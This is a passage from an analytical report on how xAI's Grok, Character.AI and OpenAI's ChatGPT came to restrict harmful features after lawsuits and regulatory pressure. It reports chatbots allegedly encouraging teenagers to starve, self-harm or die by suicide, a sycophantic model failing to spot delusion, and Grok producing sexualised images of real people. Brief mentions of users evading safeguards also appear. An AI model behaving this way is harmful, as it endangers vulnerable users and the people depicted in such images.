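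Musk initially blamed users, writing on January 3 that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI later began suing users. Its first case, in July 2026, was against a South Carolina man it accused of generating child sexual abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

People who deliberately make such images are responsible for them, but that doesn't settle whether xAI should have left the tools running. If the estimate of 3 million is even roughly right, this was mass use of a feature that worked as built, and suing a few people could not have stopped it. Virginia's attorney general argues that most other major developers had designed their products to refuse sexualised images. He also points out that Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent", according to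 AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). If competitors already had a safeguard that worked, it is hard to put most of the blame on users.

On January 9 xAI limited the image tools on X to paying subscribers. Virginia alleges that this did not stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable". Anyone willing to pay could still make the same pictures, though a paywall might do some good because it reduces the number of users and makes them easier to identify.

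On January 14 the company said it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters tested Grok over the following two weeks with photographs of themselves and their colleagues. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was producing fewer such images, so the change had some effect. The main gap seems to have been the chatbot itself, which people could still use directly to make them.

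Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under consumer protection laws on November 23, 2026. Virginia calls the January statements "false, deceptive or misleading", partly because users could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. Both states rely heavily on news reports, which limits the independent evidence their complaints add. SpaceXSI replied that it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". That is a reasonable answer when people invent new ways to trick the model, but it doesn't address users simply switching from X to the Grok app.

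A separate proposed class action alleges that xAI used Grok's abusive images to train it further, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If the allegation is true, leaving the tools running may have made the fault worse, as continued training probably did with OpenAI's agents.

### Character.AI and minors

Character.AI offers chatbots that play characters, most of them created by its users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, saying that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with its chatbots. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company has since settled the case.

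The company responded to the lawsuit with new safeguards, including messages directing users to a suicide helpline. It also said it had hired a head of trust and safety and more safety engineers. It later added a separate model for teenagers and activity reports for parents, but it let minors keep using open-ended chat for another year.

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25, with a limit of two hours a day until then. It said that journalists and regulators had raised questions about what teenagers might see, and about how such chat might affect them even if its content controls worked perfectly. For a year the company had mainly tried to make the conversations safer. The second concern undermines that approach, and the company now accepted that the conversations themselves might be the problem. It also had relatively little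 to lose by stopping, since by its own account minors were less than a tenth of its users.

Evidence has since emerged that the earlier safeguards were inadequate. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a complaint by Kentucky's attorney general that quotes conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users, some of them children, to starve or injure themselves. If the complaint is accurate, this happened after the company had introduced its first safeguards. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour in October 2026, which is mildly encouraging, but a reporter's informal test could easily miss a fault that appears only after weeks of conversation.

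Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the service would keep running while it looked for a buyer, and would close if it found none. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs. Other companies might nonetheless conclude that lawsuits or safety restrictions destroyed it.

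The sale could also undo the restriction. Forty attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a new owner could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They asked for protections for children in any sale. A buyer seeking growth would have a reason to let teenagers back in, so the court should make the restriction a condition of the sale.

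### ChatGPT and people in distress

In early August 2025, a few months after withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence. It said ChatGPT would help people think through personal problems instead of telling them what to do, and would remind them to take breaks.

On August 26, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and at times discouraged him from telling his family how he felt. OpenAI said the same day that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long conversations. This was a serious weakness because people who confide in a chatbot for months are likely to have long conversations with it. The company introduced parental controls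 at the end of September.

OpenAI has also used the argument from rarity. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages equal about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The figures don't show that ChatGPT harmed any of them, since many people have these problems without using a chatbot. But if ChatGPT answered badly in 1 percent of the conversations about suicide, it would fail thousands of people every week.

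Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier that month that the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues and could safely relax some restrictions. He said the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. This is a real drawback, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss sadness could also fail people who need to talk. But about two weeks later, OpenAI published results from a difficult set of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it had designed and scored itself. Its updated model behaved as intended in 91 percent of them, a substantial improvement from 77 percent, but still failed in the remaining 9 percent.

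In its November 2025 court response to the Raine family, OpenAI argued that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT by evading its safeguards, and that its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent. This may be a legitimate legal argument, but it is a poor safety argument, because OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT and could expect some of them to ignore the terms. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. This shows that one safeguard was working, but it also suggests that the system repeatedly detected danger and still let the conversations continue.

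When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, some users who had grown attached to the older model objected strongly. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. The users' distress was a good reason to withdraw the model gradually and with proper notice, but a weaker reason to keep it indefinitely, since emotional dependence was one of the problems OpenAI had said it needed to address.

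Lawsuits have continued. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter to end her life (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder alleges ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In October, Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more cases, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

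People often sue long after the events, so new lawsuits do not prove that the changes failed. Judging the current version of ChatGPT from these cases would require knowing when each conversation took place and which model answered.

### What came before each restriction

In all three products, the main restrictions followed public pressure, as the table shows.

| Restriction | Date | Recent pressure |
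|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's first new safeguards | October 2024 | Garcia's lawsuit, the same week |
| ChatGPT's parental controls | September 29, 2025 | The Raine lawsuit, about a month earlier |
| End of open-ended chat for minors on Character.AI | Announced October 29, 2025 | An inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, in September, and a Senate bill the day before |
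| Subscriber-only image tools for Grok on X | January 9, 2026 | Press coverage and demands from authorities in India, Britain and the EU |
| Block on putting real people in revealing clothes with Grok | January 14, 2026 | Bans in Indonesia and Malaysia, a British investigation opened on January 12 and a Californian one announced the same day |

AsiaOne describes the subscriber limit as a response to bans in Malaysia and Indonesia, but the limit began the day before Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10. The bans could have influenced only the second, stricter measure.

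There is less evidence that internal findings led to restrictions. The strongest example is OpenAI's admission in early August 2025, before the Raine lawsuit. But according to the news article that Popchanovska and colleagues used, the related changes followed broader criticism of how ChatGPT treated people in distress. Business partners also seem to have had little influence. Disney ordered Character.AI to stop using its characters in 2025, which affected particular chatbots but not minors' access to the rest. In January 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but neither company had done so when xAI announced its stricter rules.

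The reason for the company's response is clearer in an older case. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data after a breach, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service after correcting several of the problems the authority had identified, while maintaining that it had complied with the law. Because the order was formal and the block applied only to Italy, there is little doubt that OpenAI was responding to the authority.

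In the three main cases, it is hard to tell whether journalists, regulators or lawyers mattered most, because they often act within weeks of one another and rely on each other's work. A company may also have been planning a restriction before the pressure began. OpenAI released its parental controls about a month after the Raine lawsuit. It had probably started work on them earlier, though the lawsuit may have hurried their release.

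These products are also well known because they attracted so much pressure, so researchers cannot use them to learn how often companies restrict a product without pressure. For that, they would need similar incidents that never made the news, and internal records of who first proposed a restriction and who resisted it. The lawsuits may eventually make some of those records public, as litigation did with Merck's analyses of Vioxx deaths.
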